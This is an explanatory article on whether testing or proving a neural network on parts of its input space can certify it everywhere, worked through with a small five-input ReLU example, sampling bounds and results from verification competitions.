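# Can a neural network be certified by testing it on parts of its input space?

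## The question, the terms and an example network

Neural networks are functions that a computer fits to example data. Engineers have built them to keep aircraft apart, support medical diagnosis and spot pedestrians. Before such a network goes into service, somebody has to decide whether its output will be acceptable for every input it may receive. The usual check is to run the network on many inputs and compare its outputs with the desired ones. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that nobody can test every input because there are effectively infinitely many.

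In practice, people examine parts of the input space, such as a range of speeds and distances, or the inputs close to some known images. They may test those parts thoroughly, or even use the right software to prove that the network is correct throughout them. Whether this certifies the whole network depends on what they know about the remaining inputs and what they mean by "whole".

### Networks, domains and properties

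A network takes a list of numbers and returns another list, often just one number. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds fixed constants (together, an affine step) and applies a simple function to each result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from about the smallest possible network, max(0, 2x + 1). Its output is 0 until x reaches −0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Larger ReLU networks also compute functions made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function.

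The *input domain* is the set of all inputs that a claim about the network covers. For a controller that reads five sensors, it can be a box with a lower and an upper limit for each reading. A *region* is any part of the domain, such as a smaller box. People who ask about testing on "subspaces" mean regions, not the linear subspaces of algebra. Verification researchers also use the word loosely. *PICID* (2025), a paper on proofs about networks, uses "subspace" for a piece of the problem that a verifier splits off and settles separately.

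Images make the domain much harder to write down. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, note that a safety property is only expected to hold for real images, a far smaller set than all combinations of pixels. A proof needs a formal description of that set, but none is known.

A *property* is a condition that the output must meet for every input in a stated set. The field's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller for aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a network with five input measurements (distance, angles and speeds) and five possible pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing in. Another, given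 by Albarghouthi, is that the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The network advises the action with the lowest score. The part of a property about the inputs is called the precondition, and the part about the output is called the postcondition.

A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. A single counterexample makes the property false. The *failure set* is the set of all counterexamples.

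*Fast and Complete* (2020) explains that one can usually fold a property's condition on the output into the network's last layer. Proving the property then means showing that one number is at least 0 for every input in a bounded set. This number is the *margin*, which measures how far the output at a given input lies on the safe side. A negative margin is a failure. A margin of exactly 0 is a failure only if the property requires the number to be strictly greater than 0, which decides one of the cases below.

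### Tests, verifiers and certificates

A *test* runs the network on one input and checks the output. A failed test provides a counterexample, which shows that the network violates its requirement, but a passed test shows only that the network is correct on that input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, say standard testing falls short in safety-critical settings because the requirement covers every admissible input. Testers therefore adopt a *coverage criterion*, a rule for when a set of tests is large enough. Houben and colleagues list two uses for such rules, deciding when to stop testing and finding out which tests are missing.

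A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, or else to find a counterexample. It does this using guaranteed limits on the output over the whole region at once. Liu and colleagues distinguish three results: the property holds, it is violated, or the outcome is unknown. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample and report the result of that search, which can confuse newcomers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of the field's annual competition, where "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved, and "sat" means that the tool has found one.

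A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. The limits they compute can be too wide but never too narrow, and they return "unknown" when the limits are too wide to decide whether the property holds. An "unknown" result neither indicates a fault nor rules one out.

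A *certificate* is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the term more strictly, for a finite object that a simple, deterministic program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier that produced it. A counterexample is enough to show that a property is violated, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Showing that a property holds takes more, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the common form of proof, a tree in which each fork splits the problem into cases and each leaf has its own small proof. If a single leaf lacks its proof, the tree establishes nothing about the inputs that belong to that leaf, however many other leaves there are.

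### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose somebody reports that a network "has been verified on region R". Write D for the input domain and "safe" for an input at which the property holds. The report could mean any of these:

- The inputs a, b, c and so on, all drawn from R, are safe.
- Every input in R is safe.
- Every input in D is safe, and R was the region that needed the work.

Tests establish the claim about a, b and c. A sound verifier can establish the claim about all of R. The claim about D also needs an argument for the inputs outside R, and this is generally the claim people mean when they call a network certified. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, make this extra step explicit. Their method divides the possible states of the world into tiles, bounds the network's error on each tile, and relies on the condition that the tiles together contain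 every input the network could be given. Earlier proofs had mostly shown that the output is stable in small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, and did not cover the inputs between those neighbourhoods.

Proving that a function is safe on R does not prove that it is safe on the rest of D, because its values outside R could be changed in any way without affecting its behavior on R. Extending the result to D requires a further premise that links the function's behavior inside R to its behavior outside R.

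The software writer Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, describes three situations in which passed tests, combined with a further premise, amount to proof. The tester may have tried every one of a finite number of inputs. The claim may cover only the tested inputs. Or someone may have proved that the inputs in each class either all pass or all fail, so one test per class is enough.

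Wayne's title comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) used a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers to show why testing every input is impractical. The circuit has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A neural network can have far more. A standard 32-bit number can take about a billion different values between 0 and 1, so a network with only five such inputs has around 10⁴⁵ possible input combinations. Dijkstra added that testing a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases, and concluded that a convincing demonstration has to use the internal structure of the mechanism. That advice still holds for neural networks, and a very small network is enough to show why.

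### A network with five inputs

Let the input domain be [0,1]⁵, the set of all lists of five numbers x₁, …, x₅ that each lie between 0 and 1. The network is

h(x) = 1 − c · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 4.95)

and the property is that h(x) is greater than 0 for every x in the domain. The network has a single ReLU and one adjustable weight, c. Nobody trained it. It is small enough that every claim about it can be checked by hand.

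The five inputs add up to at most 5, so the number inside the ReLU is at most 0.05, reached only at the corner (1,1,1,1,1). When the sum is 4.95 or less, the ReLU gives 0 and the output is exactly 1. Above 4.95, the output falls linearly at rate c, to a minimum of 1 − 0.05c at that corner. Three choices of c give three different networks.

| c | Lowest output, at (1,1,1,1,1) | Inputs at which the property fails |
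|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | none |
| 20 | 0 | the corner (1,1,1,1,1) alone |
| 40 | −1 | every input whose sum is at least 4.975 |

With c = 10 the property holds, and the table's first row is enough to certify it on the whole domain, because the sum is at most 5 and the output is therefore at least 0.5. With c = 40 the property clearly fails.

When c = 20, the output is 0 at only one of the infinitely many input points and positive at all the others. That point is a counterexample because the property requires an output greater than 0. If the property were "at least 0", the same network would satisfy it.

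Rounding complicates this case further. In 32-bit arithmetic the computer stores 4.95 as a slightly smaller number, and the output at the corner is about −0.000004. In 64-bit arithmetic it stores a slightly larger number, the output is slightly above 0, and a test at the only counterexample passes. Ladner and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they wrote the 2026 competition's rules for checking counterexamples. They concede that the classification of inputs extremely close to a property's boundary may still depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

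### Five proved regions and the corner they miss

Suppose an engineer proves the property region by region. The first region contains every input in the domain with x₁ at most 0.95. The other four numbers add up to at most 4, so the sum is at most 4.95, the ReLU gives 0 and the output is exactly 1. This proves the property for the whole region, with the largest margin this network can have. The same argument works for the regions where x₂, x₃, x₄ or x₅ is at most 0.95.

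Each of these five regions fills 95% of the domain. An input lies outside all of them only if all five of its numbers are greater than 0.95. Such inputs form a cube with sides of length 0.05 at the corner (1,1,1,1,1), and its volume is 0.05⁵ = 3.125 × 10⁻⁷, or one part in 3.2 million. So the engineer has valid proofs for 99.99996875% of the domain. With c = 40, the network still outputs −1 at that corner.

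The proofs are correct, but they don't depend on the weight c. They hold equally for c = 10, where the network is safe everywhere, for c = 20, where it fails at one point, and for c = 40. The three networks are the same function on the five regions, so no test or proof inside those regions could tell the safe one from the others. Covering a larger percentage of the input space would not help either, as long as it left out some of the corner.

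An argument about the missing cube does help. In that cube, the sum is at most 5 and the output is at least 1 − 0.05c, which is positive whenever c is below 20. For c = 10, this gives a sixth proof, and the six regions together cover the domain. For c = 40, no sixth proof is possible because the cube contains counterexamples.

A few tests in the cube are a poor substitute for that argument. The c = 40 network returns 1 when all five inputs are 0.99, where their sum is 4.95, but it returns −0.2 when all five are 0.996. An engineer who thought to test near the corner but tried only 0.99 would have seen nothing unusual.

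### The order of work

The best first step with results of this kind is to state the claim exactly, including the domain, the property and whether the inequality is strict. The c = 20 network passes or fails depending only on that wording. As Wayne points out, a proof shows that something meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. The second step is to work out how large the failure set could be. It may be a sizeable block, a sliver or a single point, and the value of a set of tests depends on which of these it could have missed. Only then can the existing tests be judged. The next step is to cover the part of the domain that has not been examined, which requires either a proof for that part or a premise that extends the results to it. The last step is to check the certificate against the network that will actually run.

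## How small a failure can be, and when it is a single point

With c = 20, the example network fails at one corner of its domain and nowhere else. Realistic testing could miss a failure confined to a single input, but such a failure is possible only if the output lands exactly on its limit, as it does here, or if the inputs have gaps between them, as the pixel values of a digital image do. When the inputs can take every value in a range, an output strictly beyond its limit at one input is also beyond it throughout a block of surrounding inputs, although the block can be extremely small.

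### Why a violation spreads to nearby inputs

ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly. Suppose the margin at some input a is −v, where v > 0 is the size of the violation. At every input close enough to a, the margin differs from −v by less than v, so it is still negative and that input fails too.

A Lipschitz constant tells us how close is close enough. This is a number L such that the margin changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. At an input x, the margin is then at most

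−v + L × (distance from x to a),

which is negative as long as the distance is less than v/L. The failure therefore extends at least as far as the radius v/L, the size of the violation divided by the Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has such a constant, except for those with attention layers, a type common in language models.

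We can turn the radius into a volume by measuring the distance between two inputs as their largest difference in any single coordinate. The inputs within r of a then form a cube with sides of length 2r. If a lies on the boundary of the domain, part of this cube falls outside, but a length of at least r stays inside in each coordinate, provided the domain is at least that wide. With n coordinates, the failure set has a volume of at least rⁿ, where r = v/L. This argument requires the domain to have some width in every coordinate. If a property applies only when one reading is exactly 0, its domain is a slice with no width in that coordinate, and a failure fills part of that slice.

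For a classifier, the argument applies to the class scores, because the label jumps from one class to another and so is not continuous. If L is the constant for the whole list of scores, measured in straight-line distance, the gap between two scores changes at most √2 · L times as fast as the input. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses this to show that a correct label stays correct within a distance equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 · L. The same formula works for wrong labels. As Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate for a confidently wrong network guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout a neighborhood.

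### The radius and volume for c = 40

At the corner (1,1,1,1,1), the c = 40 network returns −1, so the violation is 1. If no input changes by more than d, the sum changes by at most 5d. The ReLU does not enlarge that change and the weight multiplies it by 40, which gives L = 5 × 40 = 200. The failure radius is 1/200 = 0.005.

When all five inputs are 0.995, their sum is 4.975 and the output is exactly 0. Any input with all five numbers above 0.995 has a negative output, so the formula gives the largest cube at the corner that contains only failures. Its volume is 0.005⁵, or about 3.1 × 10⁻¹².

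The full failure set contains every input whose five coordinates fall short of 1 by a total of at most 0.025. This set is a corner simplex, the five-dimensional counterpart of a corner sliced off a cube. Its volume is 0.025⁵/120, about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ (one part in 12 billion), which is 26 times the volume of the guaranteed cube. Even within the small cube that the five proofs in the previous section left uncovered, only one input in 3,840 fails.

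### Pockets and rational numbers

Researchers once took the idea of isolated failures seriously. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image classifiers change their answers after alterations too small to see. They suggested that the altered images that cause these errors might be extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that almost every test image has one next to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a rule that correctly sorts numbers into positive and negative unless they are rational. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the rule passes every random test, even though it fails on numbers arbitrarily close to each one tested. The paper then asks why a deep network would compute such a strange function.

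If the margin is continuous and an input passes only when its margin is positive, then any input x with failing inputs arbitrarily close to it must also fail, because the margin at x cannot be positive. A dense set of failures would therefore mean that every input fails.

A network's failures can occupy a tiny volume and still lie close to most inputs, because in high dimensions nearly every point is close to a set of even modest size. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. For one ReLU network, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error their search could find was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also trained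 a simpler network whose errors they could analyze with a formula, and put its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰ (a figure caption gives 10⁻¹¹).

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested whether misclassified images are isolated points. They made 125 misclassified images for each classifier they studied, added random noise to each image 100 times at every noise level, and recorded whether the wrong label persisted. The wrong label disappeared completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced it. The failures therefore occupied regions, although the regions around the original images were more stable. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that Gu and Rigazio also found the regions of failure to be relatively large and locally continuous.

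### Larger weights and more layers allow narrower failures

A larger L allows a narrower failure of the same depth. In the example, the output at the corner stays at −1 if we raise the weight c and move the threshold from 4.95 to 5 − 2/c, so that the ReLU switches on later. The failure radius is then 1/(5c). Making c 100 times larger, at 4,000, reduces the radius to 0.00005 and the volume of the failure set to about 8 × 10⁻²¹, which is 10 billion times smaller than before.

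Depth can have the same effect without any large weight. If c = 40 and the ReLU's result passes through two more layers, each of which multiplies it by 10 and applies another ReLU, the network behaves as if c were 4,000. The extra ReLUs don't change the result because it is never negative. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid L for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on these constants for eight layers of AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. None is above 11, but their product is about 790,000. With that L, a violation of 1 has a guaranteed radius of little more than a millionth. The true radius may be far larger because, as Brau and colleagues note, the product typically overestimates L by a wide margin.

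In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) asked how many evaluations it takes to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network to a given accuracy at every input, if one can only run the network. The task is difficult because some networks are zero everywhere except for a bump inside a tiny cube, and any finite set of test points leaves room for such a cube between them. The maximum height of a bump of a given width grows with the weight limit raised to the power of the number of layers. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, the number of evaluations exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. This is a worst case over all networks of that size, and someone who reads the weights can do better. But narrow errors also occur in practice. One network that they trained on 1,000 samples of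 a one-input function had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

### Outputs that land exactly on the limit

The continuity argument assumes that the size of the violation, v, is greater than 0. With c = 20, the output at the corner equals the limit without crossing it, so v and the radius are both 0, and the failure can be a single point.

A single-point failure can also occur away from the boundary. The network ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) computes the distance from x to 0.5, so its output is greater than 0 except at x = 0.5. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) includes a toy network that outputs −|x₁ + x₂| for inputs between −2 and 2, where the property to prove is that the output is greater than −5. This property holds because the lowest output is −4. If the threshold were −4 instead, the property would fail, but only at the two points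 (2,2) and (−2,−2).

A network whose output reaches the limit without crossing it can also fail on a large set of inputs. The network max(0, 2x + 1) from the previous section fails the requirement "greater than 0" for every x ≤ −0.5, because its output there is exactly 0.

A small change in c removes a single-point failure of this kind or enlarges it. With c = 19.99 the example network satisfies the strict requirement everywhere, and with c = 20.01 it fails on a set of positive volume, about 8 × 10⁻²⁶. A trained network is unlikely to hit the borderline value by chance, but such a failure can easily occur when a designer sets limits at round numbers or a network clips its output at 0.

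In classifiers, the same issue arises when the two highest scores tie. A continuous network passes through a tie wherever it switches from one class to another. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) assumes that the network then picks one of the tied classes arbitrarily. Published definitions treat ties differently. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) define robustness as the right class scoring at least as high as every other, which lets a tie pass. To rule out one particular wrong class, they require another class to score strictly higher, so the network fails if the wrong class ties for the top score. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which compares the top choices of two networks, accepts a counterexample only if a different class scores strictly higher.

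### Inputs with gaps between them

The continuity argument also assumes that there are inputs arbitrarily close to the failing one. A sensor with a digital display doesn't provide them, because its readings change in fixed steps. The table shows how many possible inputs fail for the c = 40 network when all five readings change this way.

| Readings | Possible inputs | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|
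| 0, 0.05, …, 1 | 4,084,101 | 1 |
| 0, 0.03, …, 0.99 | about 45 million | 0 |
| 0, 0.01, …, 1 | about 10.5 billion | 21 |
| 0, 1/255, …, 1 (as in 8-bit images) | about 1.1 trillion | 462 |

With steps of 0.05, the network returns −1 at the corner and exactly 1 at every other possible input. A continuous domain rules out an isolated failure this serious. With steps of 0.03, no reading falls in the failure set, so the system is safe, although the same network fails on the continuous domain.

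When the inputs are bits, an isolated failure doesn't need large weights. For bits x₁, …, x_k, the network 1 − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)) returns −1 when every bit is 1, and 1 otherwise. With 50 bits, that is one failure among roughly 10¹⁵ inputs. Replacing some of the xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ can move the failure to any other combination. *Revisiting Differential Verification* uses a more general construction, a ReLU network that reaches a particular output only when its input bits satisfy a given logical formula.

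Text has the same gaps, because a language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies between two tokens. Huang and colleagues show that two misspelled words can change a network's classification of a medical record from positive to negative, and that changing one pixel can make a network classify a green traffic light as red. That pixel may have changed a lot, though, and the failure radius limits only what happens when every pixel changes slightly.

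Floating-point numbers are discrete too, but they are usually spaced too closely for that to matter here. Just below 1, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the guaranteed cube of the c = 40 network contains around 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point inputs, all of which fail. At that spacing, a violation of 1 could be confined to a single input only if L were above roughly 17 million, ignoring rounding errors.

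### What to fix before testing

Whether a single bad input counts, or can exist at all, thus depends on details that people often leave out of a requirement. The requirement should specify whether each limit is strict, how much margin is needed and which input values can occur. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the field's standard language for properties, requires users to declare each input's number type. The previous version had no way to do this, even though verifiers often calculate with real numbers and deployed networks run on floating-point ones.

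A required margin should be part of the property from the start, because adding a tolerance later changes the problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier rounds of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than an allowed tolerance. With c = 20, "at least 0" is true, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would turn the corner into a counterexample, and an accepted counterexample from one tool would then contradict a correct proof from another. In 2026, the organizers required the input to meet its conditions exactly. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against tools that had proved the property.

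Requiring an output of at least 0.1, rather than just above 0, also gives serious failures a minimum size. Any input with an output of 0 or less then misses the requirement by at least 0.1, so on a continuous domain the failure around it has a radius of at least 0.1/L. For c = 20, L is 100 and the minimum radius is 0.001, so the failure that was a single point when the output only had to be above 0 is now a block.

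A complete requirement for the example network could be: "For every combination of the five readings, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the output is at least 0.1." The c = 10 network meets this requirement. The c = 20 network fails at one of the 10.5 billion possible inputs, and the c = 40 network fails at 21.

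## What passed tests show: random sampling and directed search

Whether testing finds failures as rare as those of the c = 40 network depends on how the tester chooses inputs. If the tester draws them at random, a short formula gives the strength of the evidence from a run of passed tests. A tester who uses the network's outputs to guide the search for a failure usually finds one much faster, but has no comparable formula for a search that finds nothing.

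### The chance of missing every failure

Suppose a tester draws each test input independently from the same distribution, and an input drawn this way is a counterexample with probability p. One test misses the failure set with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For uniform tests of the c = 40 network, p is the volume of the failure set, about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, so a billion tests have a 7.8% chance of finding a failure. A 95% chance takes about 3/p tests, because (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05 and ln 20 ≈ 3. The table gives this number of tests for several versions of the example, with the property that the output is greater than 0.

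| Network and possible inputs | p | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| c = 40, steps of 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion |
| c = 20, steps of 0.01 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 31 billion |
| c = 40, all values from 0 to 1 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 37 billion |
| c = 4,000 with the later threshold, all values | 8.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| c = 20, all values | 0 | no number is enough |

A computer that runs a million tests a second finishes 37 billion in about ten hours. Testing the c = 4,000 network would take it nearly 12 million years. With c = 20 and steps of 0.01, random testing is wasteful because it repeats inputs. After three times as many tests as there are inputs, it still has a 5% chance of missing the one that fails, while running every input once would be certain to find it.

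### What n passed tests are worth

The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n passed tests. If p were larger than 3/n, the chance of passing all n tests would have been less than 5%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The claim depends on the network staying the same. If the network fails a test and an engineer retrains it until it passes, the old tests no longer support the bound, because the engineer has fitted the new network to them. The engineer then needs fresh tests to establish the bound.

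After a billion passes, the bound on p is 3 × 10⁻⁹. This bound holds for the c = 40 network, whose p is 37 times smaller than the bound, but the network still returns −1 at the corner. No finite number of passes brings the bound down to 0. Suppose an engineer thinks c = 10 and c = 40 are equally likely. A billion passes are certain if c = 10 and have a 92% chance if c = 40, so seeing them lowers the engineer's probability for c = 40 only from 50% to 48%.

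A tester who records the lowest output as well as the number of passes learns more from the same run. With c = 40, a billion uniform tests have a 93% chance of including at least one input whose sum is above 4.95, where the output starts to fall. The lowest output in such a run has a median of about 0.53, while nearly every other test returns exactly 1. This low output is a strong hint about where to look next, and it would be missing from a log of only passes and failures.

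### The bound applies to the distribution of the tests

The probability p applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Inputs in service can be very different, even if each reading taken alone has the same distribution. Suppose the five readings come from sensors that measure the same quantity and always agree, and that this quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each reading then has the same distribution as in the uniform tests, but the c = 40 network fails whenever the common reading is at least 0.995, which happens for one input in 200. A tester who drew the five readings independently would need 37 billion tests to be reasonably sure of finding a failure that occurs within minutes of normal use.

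In milder cases one can correct the bound. If the readings in service are independent but always lie between 0.9 and 1, no set of inputs is more than 100,000 times as likely as in the uniform tests, so the bound of 3/n becomes 300,000/n. The true failure rate in this case is one in 123,000. No such factor exists for the agreeing sensors, because inputs with five equal readings had probability 0 in the uniform tests.

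### Sampling region by region

Testers often divide the domain into regions and sample each one separately, because a single bound for the whole domain could be low even if most inputs in a small region fail. If all m tests in a region pass, the failure rate there is at most 3/m, with 95% confidence.

If 1,000 regions each had a failure rate of 3/m, around 50 of them would pass all m tests by luck. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all k regions hold at once, the tester has to raise each bound to ln(20k)/m, which is 9.9/m for 1,000 regions.

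Dividing the domain doesn't by itself make a tiny failure region easier to find. In the example, we could divide the domain into 3.2 million cubes with sides of 0.05 and test one random point in each. For c = 40, all the failures lie in one cube and fill 1/3,840 of it, so the chance of finding one is 1/3,840. Testing the same number of random points across the whole domain gives practically the same chance.

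Skipping regions that have already been proved greatly reduces the number of random tests needed. The five proofs in the first section cover everything except the cube at the corner. Inside that cube, about 11,500 random tests have a 95% chance of finding a failure. If they all pass, the failure rate in the cube is at most 3/11,500, and multiplying by the cube's volume gives a bound of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for the whole domain. Without the proofs, both the 95% chance and this bound would require 37 billion tests over the whole domain.

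### The case for claims about probability

If sampling can only bound a probability, perhaps the requirement should be about a probability too. Mangal, Nori and Orso propose this as a hypothesis in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*. They argue that real inputs come from some distribution, and that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it misbehaves only at very unlikely inputs. They add that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to be correct on its entire input space.

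On this view, a proof for every input is unnecessary, and a single counterexample doesn't show that failures are too common. Sampling can estimate how common failures are, but Mangal and colleagues point out that finding a rare violation may take an impractically large number of samples. They propose reducing that number by analyzing the network's structure, much as in the five proofs above.

A trained network is fixed even if its training was random, and verifiers can prove properties of such networks over whole domains, so the argument from random training seems weak. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, cersyve, in which a property must hold throughout the bounded state space of a small control system. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved six of the benchmark's 12 properties and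 found counterexamples to the other six.

The argument from rarity is better, at least where nobody is trying to cause a failure. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second processes about 315 million inputs a year. If those inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, a billion passed tests put an upper bound of about one a year on the expected number of failures. For a fleet of 1,000 such controllers, the bound is about 950 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

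That calculation holds only if the test inputs are drawn from the distribution the network will face in use, which is hard to ensure. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution is usually unknown and suggest approximating it from the available data, but data are scarcest for the rare inputs on which rare failures occur. The distribution can also shift after the tests, for instance when a sensor ages or an aircraft flies a new route. Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them from a distribution, so one who knows a failing input can submit it every time, however small p is. A requirement that has to hold against attackers must therefore cover every input they can produce.

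### Verifiers with statistical guarantees

Some recent tools build sampling into verification. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts from statistical tolerance limits. In a simple version, which follows from the formula above, n random tests give 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of inputs drawn the same way produce an output below the lowest one observed. The paper uses samples to estimate limits on values inside the network, then feeds them into bound propagation, which normally passes guaranteed limits from layer to layer. The resulting output limits are significantly tighter, but they hold only at the chosen confidence level. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead compute a guaranteed range for the probability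 of a safe output under a given input distribution. *BaB-prob* (2025) addresses the same problem by splitting it into cases.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a mode based on conformal prediction. The basic idea is that if someone draws n inputs and then one more in the same way, the last one gives the lowest margin with probability at most 1/(n + 1), barring ties. Its developers state that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

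The competition nevertheless scored NNV's results as proofs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties in one benchmark of image classifiers as proved and came first. But when the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking the other tools' counterexamples, 19 of those 190 results counted as wrong and NNV came last. The competition report does not specify which of NNV's methods produced those 19 results. Either way, users who are told that a property is "verified" need to know whether that result comes with a confidence level.

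### How many tests it takes to know a network everywhere

Bounds on p leave room for a failure somewhere. To leave none, the tests would have to determine the output at every input to within some accuracy ε, which is the reconstruction problem that Berner and colleagues studied. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with d inputs, K layers of width up to 3d, and weights and added constants no larger than w. Any method that reconstructs all such networks to within ε needs at least

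( w^K · (3d)^(K−2) / (512 ε) )^d

tests. Halving ε multiplies this number by 2^d, which is 32 for five inputs and 32,768 for 15. In the example from the previous section (d = 15, K = 7, w = 2 and ε = 1/1024), it comes to about 10¹⁶⁰.

Berner and colleagues' theorem holds even when every test returns the exact output and the tester can choose inputs by any rule, including at random or based on earlier results. The tester knows the number and width of the layers and the limit on the weights, but nothing else about the network. The theorem covers only ReLU networks, and it requires at least three layers because a two-layer ReLU network cannot produce a bump that is 0 everywhere outside a small region.

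The proof divides the domain into more than twice as many cells as there are tests, so at least half the cells contain no test. Any of those cells could contain a bump, pointing up or down. If every test returns 0, any function the tester proposes will be wrong by at least the height of the bump for at least one possible network. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because results of 0 don't reveal where the bump is.

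Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same form, a constant to the power d multiplied by ε^(−d). Their method uses a Lipschitz constant for the whole class of networks, so that the output at a tested input is a good enough estimate for nearby inputs. The exponential growth in d is therefore unavoidable, but the constants are far from settled. For the 15-input example, the upper bound is around 10²⁴³, and they suspect that neither bound is the best possible.

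A polynomial in one variable of degree less than m has m coefficients, and m tests at different inputs determine it completely. If two such polynomials agreed on all m tests, their difference would have m zeros. A polynomial of degree less than m can have that many zeros only if it is 0 everywhere, so the two polynomials must be the same. In contrast, a modest number of tests does not generally reveal the weights of a ReLU network, even when it has only a few.

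Accuracy on average also requires far fewer samples, because the number needed grows only polynomially with d. This helps explain how a network can have excellent test scores and still be badly wrong on some inputs. Berner and colleagues also saw a mild form of this effect when they trained networks to imitate randomly chosen ones from samples. They drew 40 networks for each setting, with one or three inputs. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 11 times the average error, because the original network had spikes between the sampled points.

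### A second network that passes the same tests

Unlike reconstruction, certification requires only a yes or no answer about one property, so the theorem doesn't directly rule out certifying a network by testing it. A separate argument does rule it out, at least when the inputs can take every value in a range and the certificate relies only on the test results.

Suppose a network f passes every test in some finite set. Choose an untested input a, and a distance r small enough that no test lies within r of a, where distance means the sum of the differences in all coordinates. For five inputs, the function

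b(x) = ReLU(1 − (|x₁ − a₁| + … + |x₅ − a₅|)/r)

equals 1 at a and 0 at every tested input. A ReLU network can compute it, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Now define a second network,

g(x) = f(x) − (f(a) + 1) · b(x).

The network g gives the same output as f on every test, and −1 at a. Any rule that uses only the test inputs and outputs must give the same result for f and g, so if it certifies f, it also certifies g, which fails. The c = 10 and c = 40 networks are such a pair for any set of tests whose sums are all 4.95 or less.

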